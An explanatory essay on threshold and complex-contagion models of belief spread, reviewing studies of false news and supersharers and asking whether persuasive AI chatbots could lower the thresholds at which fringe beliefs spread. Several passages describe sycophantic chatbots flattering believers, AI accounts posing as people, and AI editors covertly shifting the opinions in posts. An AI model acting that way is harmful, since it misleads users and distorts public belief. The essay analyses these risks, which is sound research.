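# Could persuasive AI agents lower the thresholds at which fringe beliefs spread?

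## What are adoption thresholds, and how do simple and complex contagion differ?

Beliefs, habits and products spread through a population largely because people take them up from one another. Social scientists call this diffusion or social contagion, and many of their models resemble epidemiologists' models of disease. A central quantity in these models is the adoption threshold, which is the number or share of a person's contacts who must hold a belief, or take up a behaviour such as joining a strike, before that person does the same. If one contact is enough, a belief can spread much as a cold does, but if people wait for three or four of their friends, it can die out where a cold would spread easily.

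Thresholds matter for artificial intelligence because people now have long conversations with chatbots about what is true. A chatbot that can argue for an unpopular belief might take the place of some of the friends a person would otherwise wait to see adopt it first. That depends on what those friends would have contributed to the person's decision.

### Granovetter's crowd

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter considered choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, where each person's costs and benefits depend on how many others have already joined. A person's threshold is the number of others who must have joined before the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs. Someone willing to riot alone has a threshold of zero.

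His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0, one a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody will join a single rioter, and the riot ends there. The two crowds differ by only one person, but a newspaper would presumably report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second.

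Let $r(t)$ be the share of people who have joined by time $t$, and $F(x)$ the share whose threshold is $x$ or lower. Then $r(t+1) = F(r(t))$, and the process stops where $F(r) = r$. So the outcome depends on the whole distribution of thresholds, and the average can be a poor guide to it. Granovetter also modeled a crowd of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve averaging 25. As he made the thresholds more varied, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. This is a tipping point, a level beyond which a small further change moves a population from little to wide adoption.

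Some of that fragility comes from assuming that people know their thresholds exactly and always follow them. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran the bell-shaped case at the critical point with many random crowds of 100. With exact thresholds, nearly everyone rioted in about a quarter of the crowds, and the riot fizzled in the rest. When the simulated people made occasional mistakes (about 3% of the time on average), every crowd ended up rioting, because someone eventually joined before their threshold was met and filled the gap. In groups of ten, the outcome stayed hard to predict. In large populations, then, one missing person matters less than the original example suggests, and a few people who adopt "too early" can matter a good deal.

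### Thresholds on a network

The rioters in Granovetter's model can mostly see the whole crowd, but people forming beliefs see only their own contacts. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) adapts the model to this limit by having each simulated person adopt once a given fraction of their contacts have done so.

Suppose the fraction is 18%, a value Watts used. A single adopter is enough to tip someone with five contacts, because one contact is 20% of the total. Someone with ten contacts needs a second adopter, because one is only 10%. People with few contacts are therefore easier to tip. Watts called anyone whom a single adopter can tip "vulnerable". But people with few contacts also have fewer people to pass an idea on to, so they both help and limit its spread.

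A cascade is a chain of adoptions set off by a few early adopters. Watts showed that a cascade can travel far from a tiny start only if vulnerable people, those who adopt after a single contact does, form a connected cluster that stretches across the network. This fails if people have too few contacts, because the network breaks into fragments, or too many, because hardly anyone is vulnerable. Watts called the range between those limits the cascade window. With a threshold of 18%, it runs from an average of about one contact per person to about six. Once the vulnerable cluster has adopted, people who would have resisted one adopter have several adopting contacts, so they adopt too.

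Near the sparse edge of the window, cascades come in all sizes. Near the dense edge, almost every attempt dies immediately, but a rare one spreads to nearly the whole network. In one set of 1,000 trials there, exactly one spread that far, and nothing about its initial shock distinguished it beforehand. If real networks resemble these, a long record of fringe ideas failing to spread is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

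Six contacts is a small number, and a person who weighs the views of fifty acquaintances equally would need a threshold of 2% or lower to be tipped by one of them. But Watts also found that when thresholds vary from person to person, large cascades become possible in a wider range of networks. Someone with a very low threshold can be vulnerable despite knowing many people, which makes them an ideal early adopter. Lowering the thresholds of a well-connected minority could therefore matter even if everyone else's stayed the same.

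### Why one contact may not be enough

Watts wired his networks at random, so a person's contacts rarely knew one another, whereas real friends usually do. A network is clustered when a person's contacts mostly know one another, and a tie is long when the two people it links have no contacts in common. Granovetter argued in 1973 that ties to acquaintances, which tend to be long, carry "whatever is to be diffused" further than close friendships do. News of a job opening is the classic example, since close friends have mostly heard the same news already.

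Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, disputed Granovetter's claim that "whatever is to be diffused" reaches more people through weak ties than through strong ones. In a simple contagion, such as news of a football score, one contact can be enough, and each further contact is no more persuasive than the first. In a complex contagion, people become much more likely to adopt once several different contacts have adopted, an increase called social reinforcement. Centola and Macy used a stricter definition, in which no one adopts until a second source appears. Later models, including the one in Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, also give people some chance of adopting below the threshold.

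Complex contagion depends on the number of separate sources rather than the number of exposures. In a simple contagion, if each hearing of a rumour has a 10% chance of convincing someone, ten hearings convince them with a probability of $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, even if all ten come from the same person. In a complex contagion, that person counts as one source however often they repeat the rumour. The distinction matters for chatbots because ten conversations with one chatbot are ten exposures but seem to count as only one source.

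In a ring where each person is tied to the two nearest people on each side, a single tie across the ring lets a simple contagion jump to the far side and spread from there. If everyone needs two adopting contacts, the jump takes three ties between the same two neighbourhoods. Two ties convert one person, and the third, together with that convert, converts the next. A threshold of $a$ contacts requires $a(a+1)/2$ ties, so a threshold of four requires ten. Centola and Macy called such a bundle of ties a wide bridge. Clustered networks have many wide bridges, and random rewiring destroys them. In simulations with 40,000 people who had eight contacts each, a modest amount of rewiring sped up a contagion with a threshold of two, but the contagion stopped spreading once about 10% of ties were random. With a threshold of three, it stopped at about 3%.

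They also tested what happens when a few people are exceptionally persuasive. They gave some individuals, on average one per neighbourhood, enough influence to convert all their contacts unaided, and cut everyone else's influence to keep the average the same. The contagion still needed wide bridges, because the new converts had slightly less than ordinary influence with which to persuade their own contacts. As the number of very persuasive individuals grew, the spread came to resemble a simple contagion.

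The claim that long ties hinder complex contagion has held up less well than the claim that several friends can persuade someone when one cannot. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that long ties speed up a threshold contagion if people occasionally adopt before reaching their threshold. In most of Wan and colleagues' simulations, behaviour that needs reinforcement spread at least as far on random networks as on clustered ones. Centola and Macy had also allowed random errors and still found that long ties hindered spread, but their model let people drop the behaviour by chance too, which made it harder for those without nearby support to remain adopters. Part of the disagreement may therefore depend on whether such people keep the behaviour. These results don't challenge the claim about friends.

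Centola and Macy gave four reasons why people might need contact with several adopters before adopting a belief or behavior. These reasons do not apply equally to a fringe belief, such as the claim that the moon landings were staged.

Credibility applies most clearly to a belief such as doubt about the moon landings. One person may have invented a surprising story, but this is less likely if several people tell it. That inference fails if they all got the story from the same video, which listeners may well overlook. Legitimacy also applies, though more to voicing the belief than to holding it. The only person in an office who doubts the landings risks ridicule, and each colleague who agrees reduces that risk. Complementarity, where a thing becomes more useful as more people adopt it, fits a messaging app far better than an opinion about the landings. It matters when belief leads to joint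 action, such as a protest, which achieves little with only three people. Shared emotion, the excitement that people stir up in one another at a gathering, also seems to belong more to rallies and close-knit groups than to someone thinking the matter over at home.

Credibility and legitimacy also differ in whether the number or the proportion of adopters matters. In a later handbook chapter, *Complex contagions*, Centola (2022) noted that a rumour may become credible once enough people have repeated it, regardless of how many have never mentioned it. Legitimacy usually depends on the proportion of a person's contacts who have adopted a belief or behaviour, because the silence of the others signals that it is not widely accepted. Three believing friends might therefore make a claim credible to someone whether they have few friends or many, but the person with many would not feel free to say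 they believe it.

### Exposure, belief, speech and action

A belief can "spread" in four senses. A person can be exposed to a claim, come to believe it, endorse it where others can hear, or act on it, for example by refusing a vaccine or joining a march. Each may have its own threshold. Exposure takes one contact, but Centola told the magazine Undark that for a complex behavioural contagion, "we need more than awareness".

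The events do not always come in that order, and any of them can happen without the next. People repeat stories they do not believe and go along with things they disapprove of. Granovetter cited interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think stealing cars was right but stole them anyway because they would have lost face by backing out. He concluded that a threshold is "purely behavioral" and does not indicate what a person thinks is right. People also keep quiet about what they believe or have already done. Granovetter observed that when early adopters hide their choice, others whose thresholds have been passed never find out and do nothing.

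Thresholds are harder to apply to beliefs because people can hold a belief without voicing it. Granovetter described the threshold for a rumour as the number of people one must hear it from to "believe it enough to spread it", which treats believing and speaking as one step. But contacts can respond only to what they hear. Someone whom a chatbot persuades in private, and who never mentions it, becomes a believer without adding to the pressure on anyone else. Here, adopting a belief means coming to hold it, whether or not the believer then speaks about it.

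### Fringe beliefs and persuasive AI agents

A fringe belief is one that only a small minority of a population holds and that the relevant experts reject. Most conspiracy theories qualify. Expert rejection is good evidence against a belief, but a fringe belief can still be true. Continental drift was a fringe belief in this sense until the 1960s, when most geologists accepted it after rejecting it for decades. A belief must meet both conditions to be fringe. The idea that a conspiracy killed President Kennedy has had majority support in American polls, so it is not fringe in the United States, regardless of what historians think.

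A belief that is fringe in a country can also be common within a family or group of friends. Adoption thresholds depend on a person's own contacts, so someone whose closest friends all doubt the moon landings may have passed a high threshold without meeting a stranger who agrees.

A persuasive AI agent is a program that converses in ordinary language, fits its replies to what the other person writes, and tends to shift that person's beliefs. It may do this because someone instructed it to argue for a position, or without anyone intending it, for instance through sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with or flatter its user. The term covers both chatbots that people consult and AI-run social media accounts that start conversations themselves.

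Such a program could add believers without changing anyone's threshold. Granovetter borrowed an example from Max Weber in which people in the street all put up their umbrellas when a shower begins, because of the rain and not because of one another. An AI that persuaded people one by one, whatever their friends thought, would act like the rain. Granovetter added that some people do watch what others are doing, and that a man in a dry-clean-only suit will wait for fewer umbrellas than his neighbours before opening his own. An AI that acted like the suit would leave people dependent on their friends, but fewer friends would have to hold the belief first. The question is whether access to an AI that argues for a fringe belief reduces the number or share of human contacts who must hold that belief before a person adopts it, and does so enough that cascades which would have died out instead reach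 a large part of the population.

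## Do fringe beliefs spread through single contacts or through repeated reinforcement?

The cleanest way to test whether a second friend's influence makes someone more likely to adopt a behaviour is to assign people's contacts, introduce the behaviour and count who adopts it. Centola (2010) did this with 1,528 people from health websites in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*. Each participant made an anonymous profile and got six or eight "health buddies", strangers they could not write to. Whenever a buddy registered for an online health forum, the participant received an email inviting them to register too. Only participants could access the forum, so these emails were the only encouragement to join.

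Centola randomly assigned people to either a clustered network or a randomly wired one, with the same number of buddies per person. He ran six matched pairs of networks, each with 98 to 144 people, for three weeks. On average, the forum reached 54% of people in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones, and it spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. Clustering should not have helped a simple contagion, which needs only a single contact to spread, because it sends more of the messages to people who have already had one.

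People were more likely to register after receiving a message from a second buddy than after the first, and a message from a third raised the likelihood a little further. Too few people remained to show any effect beyond three messages. People who registered after more messages were also more likely to return to the forum. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one message ever came back, compared with more than 30% after two messages and 40% after three.

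Centola randomly assigned participants to positions in the networks, so friendships between like-minded people can't explain why registration spread differently between them. This makes his small experiment stronger evidence than some studies thousands of times its size. But registering is very different from adopting a fringe belief. It took almost no effort, and participants didn't risk ridicule because their contacts were anonymous strangers. Centola expected behaviours that require more effort or risk to depend even more on reinforcement, but he did not test any.

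Each message came from a different buddy, so the experiment can't separate the effect of another person from the effect of a reminder. That matters for chatbots, which can supply only the reminders. The threshold was also soft, since some people joined after a single message. In the terms of later models, the base rate (the chance of adopting per contact below the threshold) was above zero, and the reinforced rate (the chance per contact at or above it) was higher.

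### Political hashtags

Romero, Meeder and Kleinberg, in *Differences in the Mechanics of Information Diffusion Across Topics* (2011), looked for reinforcement among people going about their ordinary business on Twitter. They collected over three billion messages from more than 60 million users, and counted someone as a user's contact if the user had addressed at least three messages to them. They then took the 500 hashtags with the most users. For each one they calculated

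$$p(k) = \frac{I(k)}{E(k)},$$

where $E(k)$ is the number of people who had not used the tag when $k$ of their contacts had, and $I(k)$ is the number of those who went on to use it before another contact did.

In the most basic form of simple contagion, $p(k)$ is flat. The average curve for the 500 tags instead rose to a peak of roughly 2% at two to four contacts and then declined. A second contact therefore seemed to help much more than a twentieth.

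The curve declined faster for some topics than for others. Romero and colleagues measured this as "persistence", the area under the curve divided by the area of a rectangle as wide as the curve and as tall as its peak. Political tags such as #hcr, for health care reform, were unusually persistent. Conversational tags such as #cantlivewithout had unusually low persistence, and people who didn't adopt them after a few exposures rarely did so later. The researchers took the political result as the first large-scale validation of complex contagion, reasoning that people need more support to use a political tag because it can alienate others.

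The persistence measure doesn't justify so strong a reading. Simple contagion produces a flat curve, which also has very high persistence, so the early rise in the curves is better evidence of reinforcement than their slow decline. Sports tags were also unusually persistent, though using a tag like #golf carries little social risk. Repetition may explain part of the persistence. The typical political or sports tag appeared about ten times per user, against 3.5 times for conversational tags, so two contacts who used a political tag supplied many more sightings of it. But music tags appeared just as often per user and their effect faded quickly, so repetition can't be the whole explanation.

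Romero and colleagues also mapped the links among the first 500 users of each tag. Early users of political tags averaged 2.55 links within the group, against 1.41 for all tags, and formed more than twice as many triangles of mutual contacts. Complex contagion predicts dense early groups like these, but they would also be expected simply because people who care about politics talk to each other.

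This evidence does not directly concern fringe beliefs. Tags such as #obama belonged to mainstream politics. The sample also included only tags that had become popular, so it would have missed an idea that died out because nobody had more than one friend who held it.

### False news

Stories that fact-checkers have rejected are closer to fringe beliefs, though many are passing rumours. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) covers about 126,000 cascades of fact-checked stories that some 3 million people spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. The top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true stories rarely reached more than 1,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. After adjusting for the original poster's followers, activity and account age, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that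 people were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one.

Their preferred explanation was novelty. They compared rumours with the tweets that users had seen in the previous 60 days, and false rumours differed more from those tweets than true ones did. They did not claim to have shown that novelty causes retweets. If it does, it works against reinforcement, because a surprising story is no longer new by the time a fourth friend posts it.

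False cascades also went deeper. Some reached 19 successive retweets from the original post, whereas no true one went past ten. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, tested whether falsehoods spread by a different process by comparing only cascades of the same size. They did this because size limits depth, so a cascade of ten people can't be 19 steps deep. With size matched, nearly all the structural differences between true and false news disappeared. Differences between videos, images, news and petitions remained, so the method can detect a difference in shape where one exists. Juul and Ugander concluded that true and false news probably spread by much the same mechanism, with false news simply more infectious.

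This counts against the idea that people need to see a false story from several friends before sharing it but a true story from only one, since we would then expect cascades of equal size to differ in shape. It doesn't show that either kind of story is a simple contagion. A retweet cascade links each person to a single earlier post, so someone who had already seen the story from four friends looks the same in the data as someone who had seen it once. Even that link is often a guess, because Twitter credits every retweet to the original poster. Researchers have to reconstruct the path in between, and the risk of error grows with the size of the cascade, as *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) explains.

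*Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter* (Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger, 2025) cites a study of conspiracy and science stories on Reddit that found patterns similar to those of Vosoughi's team. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) covers the months around the 2020 American election, using over a billion posts from more than 110 million users, according to Reissman in *A New Study Uncovers How Information Spread on Facebook*. By contrast, misinformation there spread more slowly than other political content, partly because Facebook was moderating aggressively at the time. The speed of false news therefore depends on the platform and the period as well as on human taste.

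### A few accounts do most of the sharing

A small number of people share most false news, so contagion models are badly wrong about it when they treat everyone as a roughly equally active spreader, as they usually do. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) matched Twitter accounts to 664,391 registered American voters and found that 2,107 of them, about 0.3%, had shared 80% of the fake news during the 2020 election. Sharing of political news is always somewhat concentrated, but it took 11,199 people to account for 80% of the political news that was not fake. For the 2016 election, *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* cites an estimate that 0.1% of users shared about 80% of the misinformation.

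Famous users, like zealous ones, can have an outsized effect on what spreads. *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* traced about 34% of retweets of low-credibility vaccine content to verified accounts, which made up less than 6% of the accounts posting it.

If someone who follows a supersharer comes to believe that account's stories, one contact was enough, even if it took many posts. In 2020, supersharers reached 5.2% of registered voters on Twitter, a sizeable audience.

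Several heavy sharers with the same followers could also supply real reinforcement, so a handful of people might be enough to meet the thresholds of thousands of followers. *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* offers weak evidence for this. It finds that people in the fake-news network retweeted more different people, on average, than people in the networks around traditional news. But a small circle of hyperactive users retweeting each other would produce the same pattern without persuading anyone new.

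### Why the two kinds of spread look alike in data

People tend to befriend others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. They also differ in how easily they change their minds. Together, these can make a simple contagion look complex.

Suppose 1,200 people each hear a fringe belief from one friend. A thousand of them move in sceptical circles, where each believing friend has a 2% chance of convincing them. The other 200 move in receptive circles, where the chance is 20%. In both groups, a second friend is as persuasive as the first. But believers are more common in receptive circles, so half of the unconvinced people there hear the belief from a second friend, compared with a tenth of those in sceptical circles.

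| | Hear from a first friend | Adopt | Hear from a second friend | Adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical circles | 1,000 | 20 | 98 | 2 |
| Receptive circles | 200 | 40 | 80 | 16 |
| Everyone | 1,200 | 60 (5%) | 178 | 18 (10%) |

Adoption rises from 5% after one friend to 10% after a second because receptive people make up 17% of those who heard from one friend and 45% of those who heard from two. An analyst who can't see the two circles would wrongly conclude that the second friend was twice as persuasive. If second friends had been equally common in both circles, the rate would have fallen from 5% to about 4.5%, because the first friend had already converted some of the most persuadable people. Such early conversions may also explain part of the decline in the hashtag curves.

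Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues (2026), in *Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions*, worked out the general case. Simpson's paradox is the statistical effect in which a trend across a whole population vanishes or reverses within each of its subgroups. In one of their models, every group follows a simple contagion, but the strength of transmission varies widely between groups. Pooling the groups produces what looks like a threshold, with hardly any transmission until the number of adopters reaches a certain point, then a sudden jump. St-Onge, Hébert-Dufresne and Allard (2023), in *Nonlinear bias toward complex contagion in uncertain transmission settings*, simulated simple contagions on real group structures and then tried to infer the type of contagion from the results. When they ignored the differences between groups, their estimates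 were consistently biased towards complex contagion.

Conversely, spread that depends on thresholds can be mistaken for simple contagion. Suppose each of 100 people adopts a belief once a fixed number of their friends have adopted it. Ten people need one adopting friend, nine need two, eight need three, and so on. Each additional adopting friend then converts about a tenth of the people who haven't yet adopted the belief. A simple contagion with a 10% chance of adoption per contact would give the same figures.

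Outside events are a third source of confusion. If a television programme persuades three friends in the same week, the last to speak up will seem to have been persuaded by the other two. Kauk and colleagues tracked 123 fact-checked stories and found that some had as many as 31 peaks of attention. Such peaks often have outside causes, and models in which people only influence each other tend to miss them.

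Cencetti, Contreras and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks*, used the order in which people adopt to tell the types of contagion apart. A simple contagion usually reaches well-connected people early, because they have more chances to catch it. When adoption depends on the fraction of one's contacts who have adopted, as in Watts's model, well-connected people may adopt late. The team simulated both processes, along with others driven by group interactions, on records of real contact in places such as offices, schools and a hospital. A program trained on the order of adoption identified the process correctly 84% of the time when they mixed nine networks. On a single network, its accuracy stayed above 70% even when they hid four-fifths of the people.

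These scores are good, but the simulated problem was easier than the real one. In each simulation, everyone followed the same rule with the same settings, and friends were no more alike than strangers in how readily they adopted. Neither assumption would hold for the circles in the table above.

In *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view*, Andres, Ódor and colleagues (2024) studied 6,274 instances of French Twitter users adopting #GiletsJaunes, the hashtag of the "yellow vest" protest movement. They used two programs to label each adoption as simple, complex or spontaneous (coming from outside the network). Both programs had done well on simulated data, but their results differed widely on the real adoptions. One labelled 79% spontaneous and 6% complex, while the other labelled 6% spontaneous, 71% simple and 23% complex.

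The team attributed much of the problem to delay. Someone may be convinced on Monday but not post until Thursday, and friends who post in between then seem to have contributed. After retraining one program on simulations that included such delays, Andres and colleagues found that most adoptions looked simple and few were spontaneous. This is probably the best of the three answers, but it can't be checked because nobody has a real dataset in which the true mechanism is known. It also casts some doubt on the view that contentious politics needs reinforcement, since the yellow vest movement was highly contentious.

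Claims about herding face similar doubts. Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media*, analysed 126,301 Twitter cascades and concluded that people follow the crowd in sharing false rumours, more strongly at greater depth in the cascade. Liang (2021), in *Decreasing social contagion effects in diffusion cascades*, matched users on whom they follow and found that influence weakens with depth, while similarity between users matters more. Some apparent herding may therefore be rumours reaching people who were already inclined to like them.

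### Sharing a story and believing it

Nearly all of these studies count posts. Vosoughi's team did not inspect the full content of every post, as Science News noted, so they could not tell how many people retweeted a story to mock it. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) argues more broadly that people share news for much the same social reasons that they gossip, with little concern for whether it is true. On that view, the 70% gap in retweets exists because false stories are more fun to tell.

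In a rare experiment that measured both sharing and opinion, *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random set of consenting American Facebook users during the 2020 election. These users saw less political news, but the experiment detected no effect on their beliefs or opinions. This makes it hard to infer how many people believe something from how often it is reshared. However, the study covered ordinary political attitudes over a few months, in a campaign where most people had made up their minds, so it can't rule out that reshares convert a small number of people to a conspiracy theory.

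Counts of fact-checked falsehoods may also miss much of the material that changes minds. Kauk and colleagues cite research in which factually accurate but misleading content contributed 46 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as clear misinformation did. They also point to the illusory truth effect, in which repeating a claim makes it more believable. A single source can produce this effect, so a belief could strengthen with every exposure without any social reinforcement.

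### Which fringe beliefs need reinforcement

The evidence doesn't show that fringe beliefs as a class are complex contagions. The label fits worst for false stories that people share because they are surprising. Retweeting one takes a second, novelty makes the first exposure more effective than the fifth, and cascades of false stories have the same shape as cascades of true ones of equal size. The label also fails when people adopt a belief from a broadcaster or a stranger who posts often before any of their friends hold it.

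Reinforcement has better support where adopting means doing something in front of other people. Centola's experiment shows that it can matter even for registering anonymously, and the hashtag study gives weaker evidence that it matters for taking a side in public. It ought to matter most for acts with serious personal consequences, such as refusing a vaccine against the wishes of one's family, but this is an extrapolation from theory and from a test in which people only had to fill in a web form.

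The same belief can therefore spread through both single contacts and repeated reinforcement. A person might forward a video claiming the moon landing was staged after seeing it once, half believe the claim after watching three more videos from the same channel, and say so at work only after two colleagues have done the same. Platform data help least in determining whether people need to hear a belief from several friends before privately accepting it, because private belief leaves no trace until the person speaks.

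One contact is already enough for someone to forward the video, so an AI can't lower that threshold, though it could supply the first contact or make it more convincing. The colleagues are harder for an AI to replace, because a chatbot's agreement gives someone little social protection at the office.

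## Which parts of a contagion model could a persuasive AI change?

An AI could make a believing friend more convincing or take the place of a second believing friend. Either change would help a fringe belief spread, but by different amounts and in different kinds of community. The model that Wan and colleagues used to compare clustered and random networks has a separate parameter for each effect, which helps to distinguish them.

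In the model, everyone has $k$ contacts. Someone who adopts the belief stays influential for $T$ time steps, and in each step has a new chance of persuading every contact who has not yet adopted. The size of that chance depends on how many different believers the contact has met so far. Until the contact has met $i$ of them, it is the base rate, $p_1$. From the $i$th believer on, it is the reinforced rate, $p_2$. If $T = 1$, so that each believer gets one try, the probability that someone has adopted after meeting $c$ believers is

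$$P(c) = \begin{cases} 1-(1-p_1)^c & \text{if } c < i \\ 1-(1-p_1)^{i-1}(1-p_2)^{c-i+1} & \text{if } c \ge i. \end{cases}$$

If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are equal, this is a simple contagion. If $p_1$ is 0 and $p_2$ is 1, it is the strict kind of complex contagion that Centola and Macy simulated. A larger $T$ gives a lone believer more tries, but each try still succeeds only at the base rate, because repeated tries by the same person count as one source.

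### Reach and reinforcement

A belief reaches more people through random ties than through clustered ties, but most of them hear it from only one believer, while clustered ties let more people hear it from a second. Wan and colleagues compared the two kinds of network in simulations covering the whole range of base and reinforced rates. They counted a network as the winner if the belief reached at least 5% more of the population than in the other network. Clustered networks won in at most 22% of the combinations of rates, a share they reached with ten contacts per person, reinforcement from the second believer and one step of influence. Where they won, the reinforced rate was at least 1.9 times the base rate, and studies of real peer influence rarely find a ratio above two.

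The 22% is a share of possible settings, though, not of real beliefs. Clustered networks do best where the base rate is close to zero and the reinforced rate is high. If most fringe beliefs have rates like these, clustering matters for most of them, even if such rates make up only a small share of the possible settings.

On a large random network, $p_2$ hardly matters at the start, because almost nobody knows two early believers. Someone who picked up the belief from one contact has $k-1$ others to persuade, and the belief keeps spreading only if they persuade at least one of them on average:

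$$(k-1)\left[1-(1-p_1)^T\right] \ge 1.$$

The left-hand side is the reproduction number, the average number of further adopters that each adopter produces. With twelve contacts and one step of influence, the base rate has to be at least 1/11, or about 9%.

Eckles and colleagues proved in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* that if believers never fall silent, a far smaller base rate is enough for long ties to help a belief spread. They compared two networks of $n$ people with an average of four contacts each. In one, people stand in a ring and know the two nearest people on each side. The other keeps the ties between immediate neighbours and replaces the rest with random ties. Anyone with two believing contacts adopts the belief for certain. A person whose only believing contact is an immediate neighbour adopts it with probability $q$ in each step.

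On the plain ring, the belief takes $n/2$ steps to reach everyone. On the rewired one, it spreads from neighbour to neighbour until the believers form a stretch of roughly $\sqrt{n}$ people. By then, two of their random ties probably lead to the same distant person, who adopts the belief and starts a new stretch. Growing a stretch of that length takes around $\sqrt{n}/q$ steps, so the rewired network is faster once $q$ is well above $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.1% for a million people. The proof gives only the order of magnitude. In simulations with 1,000 people, the rewired network was faster once $q$ passed 0.74%. The team also ran the process on real networks, including American college friendships and villages in China, India and Uganda, with a 5% chance of adopting after one contact. Rewiring a tenth of the ties sped up the spread in all five sets of networks.

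Most of the gap between a required base rate of 0.1% and one of 9% comes from $T$, the number of times a believer tries to pass the belief on. In the theorem, a believer keeps trying forever, so even a very unlikely transmission eventually happens. With $T = 1$, a believer tries only once. If people who think the moon landings were staged keep saying so for years, long ties probably carry the belief already, and an AI that raised the base rate would mainly make it spread faster. If they lose interest after a month, or their friends stop listening, the same AI could determine whether the belief spreads at all.

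### Where an AI could enter

Most obviously, an AI could raise $p_1$ through a private conversation. For example, someone whose friend doubts the moon landings asks a chatbot about them, and the chatbot argues for the friend's view. The friend is still the only doubter they know, but is now more likely to convince them.

An AI could also stand in for one of the $i$ contacts. If $i$ is two and a person treats the chatbot as a second believer, one human friend would persuade them at the reinforced rate. This would be a much bigger change than most plausible increases in $p_1$, but the person would have to treat the chatbot's agreement as separate evidence or feel that it made the belief socially acceptable. A chatbot seems more likely to add credibility than legitimacy. Many AI-run accounts posing as people might have more effect than one chatbot, though *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics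 Programmable* (2026) found no detectable effect from 5 or 20 AI agents in a simulated population of 200, and did find one from 80.

Raising $p_2$ means making a person more likely to adopt a belief that two of their contacts already hold, for example when two friends have half convinced someone and a chatbot removes the last objection. Because $p_2$ does not appear in the condition for spread on random networks, raising it does little for a belief that is just starting to spread along long ties. It could do much more inside a close-knit group.

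A chatbot that flatters believers might instead lengthen $T$ by keeping them interested in the belief and talking about it, which could help the belief spread even if the chatbot never persuaded a sceptic. Lengthening $T$ can matter as much as making believers more persuasive. With twelve contacts, a base rate of 2% and one step of influence, each believer produces 0.22 further believers. Making believers five times as persuasive raises that to 1.1, and letting them talk for five steps at the original 2% raises it to 1.06, both just enough for the belief to keep going.

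All of these routes depend on human contacts, whereas an AI that persuaded people who knew no believers would seed the network from outside. *Kinetics of social contagion* (Ruan, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2015) examines a trickle of outside adopters in a version of Watts's threshold model where some people never adopt. Everyone else eventually does, however thin the trickle, but only because nobody in the model can change their mind back. The speed of adoption depends on how many people are refusers. When refusers are few, the outside adopters set off small cascades that join into a large one. When refusers are many, the cascades stay small and the trickle itself accounts for most of the adoption. In one simulated case, with seven contacts per person and a threshold of 20%, the change came when about 70% of people were refusers. If most people would never accept a belief, an AI promoting it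 might therefore add few believers beyond those it persuades directly.

An AI can also alter the messages friends send each other. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to improve people's posts on contested topics without changing their meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed, for instance towards gun control and against atheism. The paper models such an editor as an "invisible neighbor" with a fixed opinion who influences everyone in the network. People who read an edited post shift their opinions slightly, then write posts of their own, which the AI also edits. In simulations on a Twitter network of about 80,000 users, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the bias that a single round of editing would introduce. The topics were mainstream, however, and an AI editor might equally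 tone down a post claiming that the moon landing was staged.

An AI that corrects false claims can change the same parts of the model in the opposite direction. It can lower $p_1$, shorten $T$ by talking believers out of the belief, or turn waverers into refusers. When people respond to the share of their contacts who hold a belief, refusers hinder its spread because they don't pass it on but still count in the total number of contacts. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) models both directions at once, with sycophantic chatbots keeping a society in a false belief while "teachers" supply evidence, and calculates when the average opinion escapes that belief.

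### Making a single friend more convincing

Suppose that reinforcement begins with the second believer ($i = 2$), that the reinforced rate is 0.30, and that each believer tries once. An AI raises the base rate from 0.02 to 0.10. After one believing contact, the share of people who adopt rises from 2% to 10%. After two, it rises from

$$1-(0.98 \times 0.70) = 31\% \quad \text{to} \quad 1-(0.90 \times 0.70) = 37\%.$$

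The AI has multiplied the effect of a lone believer by five and the effect of a pair by only 1.2.

Without the AI, two believers who each talk to a different person produce $2 \times 0.02 = 0.04$ new believers on average, while two who talk to the same person produce 0.31, nearly eight times as many. With the AI, the figures are 0.20 and 0.37, so talking to the same person produces less than twice as many. The belief behaves more like a simple contagion because the AI reduces the advantage of two believers talking to the same person.

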